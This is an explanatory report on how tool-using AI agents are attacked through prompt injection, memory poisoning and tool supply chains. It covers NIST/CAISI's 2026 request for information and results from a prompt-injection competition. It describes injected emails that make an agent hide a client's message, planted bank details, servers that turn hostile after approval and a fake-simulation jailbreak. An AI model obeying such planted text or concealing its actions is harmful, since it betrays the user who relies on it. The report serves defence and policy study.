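# Prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool supply-chain attacks on AI agents

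## How a tool-using agent takes in text and acts on it

An AI agent is a generative AI model plus software that lets it call tools and take actions at its own discretion. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. The US standards agency NIST uses nearly the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves.

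An agent chooses each action based on the text it is given, and people other than its user write much of that text. Attackers can exploit this in three ways. Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads for its task, such as an email or a web page. Memory poisoning puts false or hostile content into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. A tool supply-chain attack reaches the agent through the authors, registries, packages, servers and updates that supply its tools.

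### Once round the loop

A small firm might use an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent reads its user's email and the firm's shared files, remembers her preferences from week to week, and can pay invoices from the company account. She might ask it to go through her new email and pay any invoices due that week.

Before the model gets that request, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The order varies between products, but the developer's standing instructions usually come first. The scaffold includes with them the tool descriptions (what each tool does and how to call it), short notices of any add-on instructions the user has installed, and whatever it has retrieved from memory. The user's request comes after these.

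The model then writes either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case a request for the unread mail. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the scaffold runs the call with the access the user has granted, adds the result to the context, and invokes the model again on the whole text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model generates a message marked as the end of its turn.

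On the second pass, the context contains the mail, including an invoice from a supplier. The model calls the file tool to look up the supplier's bank details. On the third pass, it calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. On the fourth, it has no more tools to call, so it writes a message to the user saying that it has paid one invoice and that a client is waiting for a reply.

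In a conventional accounting program, a programmer decides in advance which field of the invoice becomes the payee. Here nobody has decided that. The model works it out afresh on each pass from everything it has been given so far, and the email from the first pass is normally still in the context when the model composes the payment on the third. (Very long conversations are an exception. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, the software drops part of the history when it outgrows the model's limit, and the user may not know which parts remain.)

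The user probably reads only the agent's last message. Most agent products show a log of tool calls, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. If so, an agent can pay the wrong account and report success, and the user may not notice even though the log shows the payment.

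### Where the tools, skills and memories come from

The firm that built the assistant could have connected a mail tool written by someone else through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP as an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data. Programs that offer tools under this standard are called MCP servers. A server can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service that somebody else runs. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the application opens a separate client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of the parameters it accepts and, optionally, annotations about its behaviour. The model can then find and call those tools without the user naming them.

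Two provisions in the Model Context Protocol specification bear on security. Clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and there "should" always be a human able to refuse a call. In a technical standard that word marks a recommendation, and the protocol leaves the design of the user interface to whoever builds the application. The list of tools may also change over time, so what the user approved in March need not be what the model reads in June. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog adds that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, which puts descriptions by unrelated authors side by side in one context. (Since the revision of July 2026 the protocol itself keeps no session between requests; a server that needs continuity can issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back on later calls.)

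A skill is an installable folder containing a text file of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Under the Agent Skills standard, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, and reads the full instructions when a task matches. It may then open other files in the folder or run the included code, which the model may not have read. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDF forms whose script the model can run without loading it into its context. This saves a lot of text, but it also means that a review of the skill has to cover the code as well as the written instructions. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct the model to exfiltrate data (send private data somewhere an attacker can read it), and advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before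 installing it.

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. Usually, the scaffold saves notes in a file or database and pastes some of them into the context in later sessions, while the model itself stays unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts memory among the product features that lie outside the model. The office assistant might hold notes that its user likes short summaries, that she pays suppliers on Thursdays, and that one supplier has moved to a new bank. All three return to the context as plain text, and an attacker could profit by planting the third.

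### Who can write to the context

Each kind of text in the assistant's context has a usual author, but other people may also be able to add to it.

| Text in the context | Usual author | Who else may get text in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company that built the assistant | The model's supplier, through its own system messages |
| Tool descriptions | The author of each tool or MCP server | Anyone who gains control of the server or its updates |
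| Skills | The author of the skill | Anyone who can alter the package on its way to the user |
| User's request | The user | The author of anything she pastes in |
| Retrieved memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | The authors of whatever the agent was reading when it made the note |
| Tool results | The tool, and the authors of what it fetches | Anyone who can email the user or edit a shared file |

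Text in the bottom row is the easiest for an attacker to supply, because sending someone an email takes no permission. Writing a tool description is harder, because the attacker has to get a tool installed or take over an existing one, but that description can then be present in every session.

Scaffolds label all this text by origin. In OpenAI's format, each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets the role, so the role shows where the application put the text, even if someone else wrote it. According to OpenAI, tool documentation arrives in a system or developer message, even when a stranger's MCP server supplied the wording. According to Anthropic, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model should respect most. None of the five roles is for memory, so a scaffold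 has to file a retrieved note under one of them, and the note may then have more authority than the email it was based on.

### What the labels can and cannot do

Even if the labels were always accurate, they would not work as access rules do. When an operating system denies a program access to a file, the check happens outside the file, so nothing written in the file can change the result. A model has no such separate check. It receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the markers that separate roles are part of that sequence.

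*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes this formally. Let *s* be the developer's trusted instructions and *u* the untrusted content. The model's input is *x* = *s* ‖ *u*, the two joined end to end. An embedding function *E* turns each token into a list of numbers, and the model computes its next action from *E*(*x*₁), *E*(*x*₂) and so on. Each token in *x* comes from a trusted or untrusted source, but *E* takes only the token as input. The word "pay" therefore has the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. To treat the two differently, the model must infer the difference from the surrounding text, including role markers.

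Developers train models to make that inference. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool messages have no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. This is the intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI said so again in March 2026, giving as one reason that no training process can cover every situation a model will meet.

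To test how much role markers influence a model, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded each passage. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when they were all removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text. In that conversation, the classification depended on the style of the writing, and the markers made almost no difference. The classifier measures how a model represents text, and a model could in principle represent a passage as having the wrong role and still behave properly.

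*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines how models behave when instructions conflict. In one synthetic test, a system prompt told the model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model kept to the system prompt 61.7% of the time with one harmless exchange in between, and never with eight. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the same model answered correctly nearly every time, so it could recognise the ranking and still fail to apply it. Answering in French does little harm, and the model remained highly compliant with the higher-ranked instructions at every length in tests of attempts to extract protected information. Labels clearly have some effect, but how much depends on the model, the task and the amount of text in between, which makes them unreliable as a security control.

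Better labels would not remove another difficulty. Kariyappa and Suh point out that the same message can be data or an instruction, depending on what the user has asked for. Their example is an email asking when a company's next model will come out. The question is data to report if the user wants a summary of her inbox, but something to act on if she has asked the agent to answer her mail. The office assistant handles messages like this throughout the day. An invoice is an outsider's request for money, and the assistant is there to act on such requests, so a blanket rule against acting on requests in emails would stop it from doing its job.

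### Three points of attack on the office assistant

An attacker who knows the user's email address can send a message to the inbox the assistant reads. The next time the assistant checks the inbox, the message enters its context as a tool result and may influence its later tool calls. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in attacking agents that included a very similar scenario. In it, a user asks for her urgent mail, the attacker controls the body of one marketing email among the results, and the user sees a summary at the end. Anyone with permission to edit a shared file can plant text in the same way.

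An attacker can also reach the assistant's memory indirectly, through the notes it saves. Suppose a false email announces new bank details for a supplier, and the assistant makes no payment that day but notes the change. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives and the scaffold retrieves the note. The email is no longer in the context, and unless the scaffold stored the source with the note, neither the model nor the user has any sign that the account number came from a stranger.

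The assistant might also have tools installed from several sources, such as one company's mail server, another's payment tool, and an invoice-processing skill that the user found in a public registry. Whoever controls one of these can put text into the tool description or the skill, and the model will receive it even in sessions where the user opens no mail. They can also attack without influencing the model, for example by changing a payment tool's code so that it alters the account number after the model has filled it in correctly.

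## The threats named in the US government's request for information

On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a request for information asking the public what can go wrong with systems like the office assistant and what would make them safer. It took comments under docket number NIST-2025-0035 until 9 March. The request imposed no obligations on anyone, and CAISI wanted the responses for its evaluations of AI systems and for technical guidelines it might write later.

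### What the request covers and leaves out

Under NIST's definition, a generative AI model counts as an agent system if it has tools it can use at its own discretion, even if it contains several sub-agents or runs with little or no human oversight. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The office assistant qualifies because it can pay an invoice. An assistant that could only read and summarise mail probably would not, although a stranger's email could still make its summary false.

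CAISI also told commenters to leave out three subjects unless they could tie them directly to the security of agents. The first is generative AI security in general. The second is ordinary chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation systems (which look up documents and give them to the model before it answers) that aren't set up to act on their own. The third is the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers separately in NIST AI 800-1.

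CAISI asked about "novel risks" that come from putting a machine-learning model inside a software system. It also excluded flaws that agents can share with any other program, such as weak authentication or badly managed memory.

### The three categories

NIST divides those novel risks into three numbered categories:

1. Risks from adversarial attacks at training time or at inference time, which is when the finished model is running. The model may interact with hostile data, as in indirect prompt injection, or data poisoning may compromise it.
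2. Risks from models with intentionally placed backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
3. The risk that an uncompromised model's own behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. The examples are specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not intend, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives more generally.

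Many later accounts reword this list. The first was NIST's own news item of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which also gives three categories, but not quite the same ones.

| | Notice, 8 January | News item, 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adversarial attacks at training or inference time, with indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as examples | Models interacting with adversarial data, with indirect prompt injection as the example |
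| Second | Models with intentionally placed backdoors | Insecure models, with data poisoning as the example |
| Third | Uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability | Models whose actions harm security even without adversarial inputs |

The news item sorts risks by whether they start in the input, the model or the model's choices, and it drops the word "backdoor". This arrangement is arguably better than the notice's, because an attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so the same bad model could go in either of the notice's first two categories. But the notice is the text CAISI put out for comment, and a document that claims to follow "NIST's categories" may be following either version.

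### Where the three attack routes fall

In its notice, NIST gives prompt injection as the example of hostile data in the first category, and in question 2(a) it asks about measures to make models more robust to prompt injection.

The request does not mention memory poisoning. The word "memory" occurs once, in "memory management processes", which refers to how a program uses the computer's working memory and is an example of the ordinary flaws that the request sets aside. No question mentions the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Memory poisoning still fits the first category, because a planted note becomes hostile data at inference time once the scaffold pastes it into the context. A commenter who already knew about the attack could raise it there, but the questions would not have suggested it to anyone else.

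In the notice, "data poisoning" means compromising a model through its training data. An attacker plants material in the data a developer trains on, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and affects everyone who uses that model. Memory poisoning, which the notice does not name, changes what an agent has stored and leaves the weights alone. If the office assistant has stored false bank details for a supplier, the damage is limited to one firm, and deleting the note repairs it, provided somebody works out which note to delete. Cleaning the model's training data would not protect that firm from this attack.

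Several questions touch on the tool supply chain. Question 3(a) asks how methods for finding threats and detecting incidents compare with traditional practice, "including supply chain security". Question 3(c) asks what documentation the upstream developers of models "and their associated components" could pass to the companies that build agents on them. A third-party tool might count as an associated component, though the phrase more naturally describes things that ship with the model. A third-party MCP server fits at least as well under question 4(c), which lists web services and servers among the "counterparties" an agent deals with. Question 2(d), about patching and updating agent systems, has some bearing on tools that change after the user has approved them.

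Because CAISI set aside ordinary software flaws, its request covers only part of this attack. An attacker who controls a payment tool can put hostile wording in its description, which works by influencing the model and is therefore a novel risk in CAISI's sense. The same attacker can also alter the tool's code, but this exploits nothing about machine learning, so it falls outside the request.

CAISI named nine questions for commenters short of time to answer first. Question 3(a) is on that list, but 2(d), 3(c) and 4(c) are not, which may have affected which questions commenters answered. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review of the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, indexes the questions each organisation answered. It lists OpenAI as answering all nine priority questions and a few others, but not 2(d), 3(c) or 4(c). The index is too rough to use for counting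 answers across all the filings; for instance, it omits Anthropic's answer to 1(d).

### What CAISI asked about controls, assessment and environments

The second group of questions in the NIST notice is about security practices. CAISI asked which controls work at the level of the model, the agent system and the human overseer, and how mature each is in research and in use. It asked whether a control that works for one agent still works when the model, the scaffold or the tools change, and what will have to change as agents become more capable. It also asked which existing cybersecurity guidelines apply, how widely companies have adopted them, and whether any established good practice is wrong for agents.

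The third group of questions is about assessment. Question 3(a) covers finding weaknesses during development and detecting incidents after release. Question 3(b) is about how to assess a particular agent, given that not every threat applies to every agent. Assessing the office assistant would require knowing which model it uses, which tools it has installed, who runs those tools and what it writes to memory. Part of question 3(c) is about disclosures that could themselves create vulnerabilities, since a full list of an agent's components is also useful to an attacker. Question 3(d) covers the documentation that users get.

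In the fourth group of questions, CAISI asked how to limit an agent's access to its environment, how to monitor that environment, and whether privacy or other laws hinder that monitoring. Question 4(b) is about rolling back unwanted actions, including whole sequences of them. Persistent memory complicates this. The firm might recover a payment to the wrong account, but if the false bank details stay in the assistant's notes, the assistant will pay the next invoice to the same account. A rollback would have to cover the agent's memory as well as its actions, but question 4(b) covers only actions.

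The last question in the group, 4(e), asks whether agents are already widely used on the open internet and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic.

### What the commenters agreed on

In May 2026, NIST published a summary of the comments as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that worry about those threats is holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and promote standards.

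Wallsten and Lam count more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position they found was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks with supplements for agents rather than build a new one. They call indirect prompt injection the consensus top threat and say commenters rejected defences inside the model as insufficient. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, all argued for at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules.

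It is hard to tell how much the agreement on prompt injection means, because CAISI had used the term in its notice. The notice did not mention persistent memory, yet Wallsten and Lam found that commenters repeatedly gave it as a reason for treating agents as different in kind from chatbots and traditional software. This suggests that practitioners already had the subject in mind and that its omission was a gap in the notice.

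### Where commenters raised memory and tools

In its answer to question 1(a), Anthropic (2026) named prompt injection, persistent memory poisoning and tool supply chain compromise. It drew these from its own security research and red-teaming (simulated attacks on its own systems) and did not claim to have observed them in real incidents. Anthropic also observed that an agent can cause the same harm as memory poisoning without an attacker, by saving a wrong guess or an outdated fact and relying on it in later sessions. An attacker can exploit the same process by planting misleading material for the agent to save. In both cases, any scan of incoming text happens long before the harmful action.

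BSA, a trade association for software companies, also raised this subject. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA listed four threats specific to agents, one of which was that they retain information over time, so hackers could hijack them by poisoning their data sources. BSA's "poisoning" concerns the information an agent has retained, but someone who has just read the notice could easily think it means training data.

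The proposals on memory were mostly about containment. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse and malware, advised designers to assume a breach and to stop one compromised agent from reaching other agents, shared memory or high-value systems. Anthropic recommended "state isolation", so that the context and memory of one session cannot contaminate another. Anthropic presumably means sessions that should share nothing, such as those of two different customers, because isolating every session would abolish persistent memory. This would protect one customer from another's poisoned notes, but it would not protect the office assistant, because the bad note and the later payment belong to the same user.

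Anthropic argued that traditional supply-chain frameworks cover only half the problem with tools. These frameworks treat a compromised component as code that may do harm when it runs, but a compromised tool can also carry out prompt injection, because the text it returns goes straight into the model's context. Anthropic considered remotely hosted tools more dangerous than locally installed ones, because the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval, whereas a user can inspect a local tool and pin it to one version. It named curation, or review by a trusted party, as the main defence today. Anthropic runs a reviewed directory itself, which is a reason to want other evidence that curation works well.

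The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for online identity, cited researchers' demonstration of the same danger, in which an MCP server offers a random fact of the day, behaves harmlessly at first, and later starts stealing data. The Foundation also warned that a malicious server's tool descriptions can manipulate an agent into revealing secrets or running harmful code.

M3AAWG used "supply chain" differently, warning that models and training data add risk to an already complicated software supply chain. It wanted developers to sign model files cryptographically, which shows that a file comes from its stated publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Signatures would reveal tampering on the way to the user, but not an attack by the operator of the random-fact server, who is the publisher and can sign the hostile version too.

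Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) reports "significant gaps" in guidance on how agents should get access to tools, and asks NIST to consider investing in research on resistance to prompt injection. Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses terms closer to CAISI's own. It lists backdoors, indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as strategic risks, then discusses Russia, China and Iran. It recommends making transparency, auditability and accountability basic design requirements, based on what the government learned when it connected its own computers to networks.

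### How new the threats are

Question 1(a) asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", and commenters disagreed about how much fits that description. CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, wrote that many of the underlying questions (secure inputs, monitoring and access control) are old. The difference, in its view, is that an organisation now has to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution, because the agent interprets its inputs and chooses its own actions.

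The OpenID Foundation put credential sharing, in which an agent works under somebody else's login, ahead of context manipulation and the other threats on its list. Credential sharing is close to the authentication problems that CAISI had set aside as common to all software. The two views are partly compatible, because a planted email does the most harm when a borrowed login gives the agent the authority to carry out its instructions. But they lead to different first steps. A firm that follows the OpenID Foundation's priorities would begin by giving its assistant a separate, limited account, which would reduce the damage from a successful injection without making injections any rarer.

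A large group of commenters wanted to go further and give each agent its own identity, with verifiable credentials that an administrator can revoke at machine speed. According to Wallsten and Lam, this group included Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare, and several members were promoting their own designs as the foundation for this approach.

### Agents that do harm without an attacker

In its answer on threats, Anthropic gave the most space to a problem that involves none of the three attack routes. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. She means the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. In another, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which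 it has permission to read.

Anthropic contended that NIST's existing publications do not cover such cases, because each addresses an outside attacker or a human misusing the system. AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, excludes failures caused by design flaws. AI 800-1 deals with deliberate misuse. The first public draft of AI 600-1, the profile for generative AI, named misalignment as a risk, but NIST removed that language from the final version. SP 800-61, on incident response, defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with "an attacker". Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft made the same complaint about the definition.

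The criticism is fair for those documents but only partly fair for the request, because CAISI's third category covers uncompromised models that threaten security. However, CAISI describes the harm in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Anthropic argues do not always fit. In the salary example, the agent read only data it was allowed to read, so it did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense.

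The same gap affects attacked agents. According to Anthropic, the detection advice in SP 800-61 is to look for unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. When a planted email leads the office assistant to pay a stranger, the assistant uses its own valid login and its ordinary payment tool, so the firm's monitoring would show much the same activity as if the assistant had made a mistake.

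### How far government should go

Commenters wanted guidance but disagreed about how specific it should be. The trade associations asked for voluntary advice. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. Anthropic similarly asked NIST to focus on definitions, measurement and evaluation of models, and opposed fixed security patterns for multi-agent systems while companies are still trying out designs.

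Others asked for particular designs. M3AAWG wanted security rules built into the operating system's kernel or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so that an agent could not bypass them. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, told CAISI to prefer virtual machines to containers for isolating agents, because containers on one computer share its kernel. If CAISI followed the general advice to avoid prescription and said only "isolate the agent", developers could still choose the weaker method.

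Voluntary guidance may also become more binding than its supporters expect. Wallsten and Lam, who take an economic approach and worry mainly about competition, argue that courts are likely to treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and that insurers would then adopt it and federal purchasing rules would incorporate it. If they are right, the company whose identity system NIST picked would gain a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter they found that directly raised the effect on competition. It asked NIST not to write guidance that assumes the resources of a very large cloud company.

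CAISI asked in question 5(d) how other countries are handling these problems, and what the benefits and drawbacks of their approaches are. Some foreign and state bodies submitted comments. Wallsten and Lam list Japan's national body on the international standards committee for AI, which wrote mainly about assessment, and the California Privacy Protection Agency.

### CAISI since the request

NIST AI 800-5 reports what commenters said and leaves the guidance they asked for to later documents. In its January news item, NIST described that future work as voluntary guidelines and best practices. NIST has meanwhile reorganised the consortium of outside organisations that advises it on AI measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including ones on testing and evaluation, documentation, and chemical and biological security.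 No group's title mentions agents, although the testing group could take them up.

The body that issued the request began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 the press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published on 12 October, uses that name and relays a report in The Information that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The report is based on an unnamed White House official, who attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

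## Prompt injection: how it works and how often it succeeds

Commenters on CAISI's request broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the top threat to agents. How often it works depends on the model, how many tries the attacker gets and what the testers count as a success. Published success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 alone range from 0.5% to 63%.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the model's input. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its refund policy. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in material that the agent reads for its task, which may include calendar invitations (Google, 2025). The indirect form goes back to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Dziemian and colleagues cite that paper and earlier work by Perez and Ribeiro as the origin of the distinction.

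Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent's user. Someone attacking a shop's chatbot can usually get only what the chatbot can give a customer, whereas a hostile email to an office assistant can exploit the user's access to her mail and the firm's money. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user.

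### One email, from inbox to summary

Suppose the office assistant's user asks whether anything urgent has come in. The mail tool returns a client's message about a contract she must sign by Friday, a few newsletters, and a marketing email from an attacker. Part of the attacker's email looks like an instruction from someone with authority over the assistant. It tells the assistant to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary.

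If the model mistakes the attacker's text for a genuine instruction, it writes a tool call that marks the client's message as read. The scaffold runs the call because it is correctly formed and the user has given the assistant permission to manage her mail. The model then summarizes the other messages and tells the user that nothing is urgent, so she misses the deadline.

This example is based on a scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. They chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, so that the tool call would not look out of place. In one of their coding scenarios, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the attacker tries to make the agent add a backdoor to the software.

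Attackers need no extra technical skill to hide the attack. They can add an instruction to the injected text that tells the model not to mention the harmful action, or to give an innocent explanation for it.

### Why filtering is not like escaping

Web developers faced a similar problem with databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Developers prevent this by escaping the input, which means marking special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. A better method is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. Both methods work because a database language has a fixed grammar, so if the developer applies either one correctly, nothing the visitor types can become a command.

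A language model has no formal grammar that separates instructions from data, and role markers do not separate them reliably. Any sentence might work as an instruction, so there are no special characters to escape. Filtering therefore has to depend on what the text means and what the model is likely to do with it.

Filters that look for suspicious phrases block harmless text and miss some attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched half of a monthly archive of the public web for 3,963 known injection phrases and variants of them. They found 27,860 matches and kept 12,075 (43%) after review. The discarded matches came from sources such as tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. In a separate scan by Google, most matches were educational material. A filter that blocked all these pages would stop a security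 engineer's agent from reading about prompt injection. Missed attacks are harder to count because a search for known phrases cannot find unknown ones. An attacker's email saying that a supplier has changed banks, for example, need not contain any suspicious phrase.

The software developer Simon Willison has argued that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" as security. An attacker will keep looking for the 1% that get through, and needs only one success to steal data.

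Google, whose work on detecting injections he was criticising, expects no single defence to solve the problem and relies on several layers. Even an imperfect filter helps. One that stops 99% of malicious messages forces an attacker without inside knowledge to send about a hundred times as many, and somebody may notice the failures. It also stops attackers who copy each other. There seem to be many of these, since Khodayari and colleagues could assign 95% of the injections they found to 54 templates. However, layers help only if they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 1% of messages would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in 100 if they missed the same ones. An attacker who can test messages against both filters will look for ones that pass both.

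Nobody at the big developers seems to expect a defense equivalent to input escaping soon. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, wrote in April 2026 that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

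Much of the public evidence on success rates comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Staff from several companies whose models were tested helped design the competition and co-authored the paper, but the website hid the models' names from participants.

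The agent called tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with one slot for the attacker's text in a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. Participants filled the slot and watched what the model did, and they could try as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging.

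In 32 scenarios, a submission had to pass two judges. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the target call. The second was a language model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the score had to exceed 7 on each. Concealment was always one of the criteria, and some scenarios also required the answer to mislead the user about what the agent had done. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

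The attack success rate here is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts, including those that the participant never submitted. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

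Across all the models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-using agents and 2.5% on coding agents. The order differed for some models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable as a computer-using agent, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.31) that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trains its family of models seems to matter more than how capable the models are.

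The concealment requirement makes the published success rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its answer also satisfied the second judge. For Opus 4.5, that share was 23.7%. Dividing its published success rate of 0.5% by that share implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, though this is approximate because some scenarios used only one judge. When the second judge was not satisfied, the final answer may have given the user some sign of the attack. That would help if an email had been wrongly marked as read, because the user could still open it, but a payment may already have gone through.

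#### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. About 53% worked against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks that had beaten a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. The set included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the office assistant uses therefore has a good reason to develop the attack against the most resistant model available.

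A group of 63 almost identical attacks from one participant succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The participant presented the conversation as a simulation and offered the model a fake control panel for it. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. But even the most successful of the 27 broad strategies they identified, which plants fake reasoning for the model to adopt as its own, succeeded in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it.

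#### Are the rates too high or too low?

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Someone attacking the office assistant by email would have to guess what its user would ask, which tools it had and what the user's other messages said. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

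"Upper bound" is too strong in one respect, because the denominator includes every failed experiment, by beginners as well as experts. A real attacker can experiment in private and send only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the same model that each had originally broken, at least half succeeded again for the Claude and GPT families. So an attacker who has a working message for Opus 4.5 and can reproduce the conditions has a much better than 0.5% chance of success. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a stranger's inbox, and the Arena data can't be used to estimate how much of the advantage would remain.

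### What repetition does to a small rate

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

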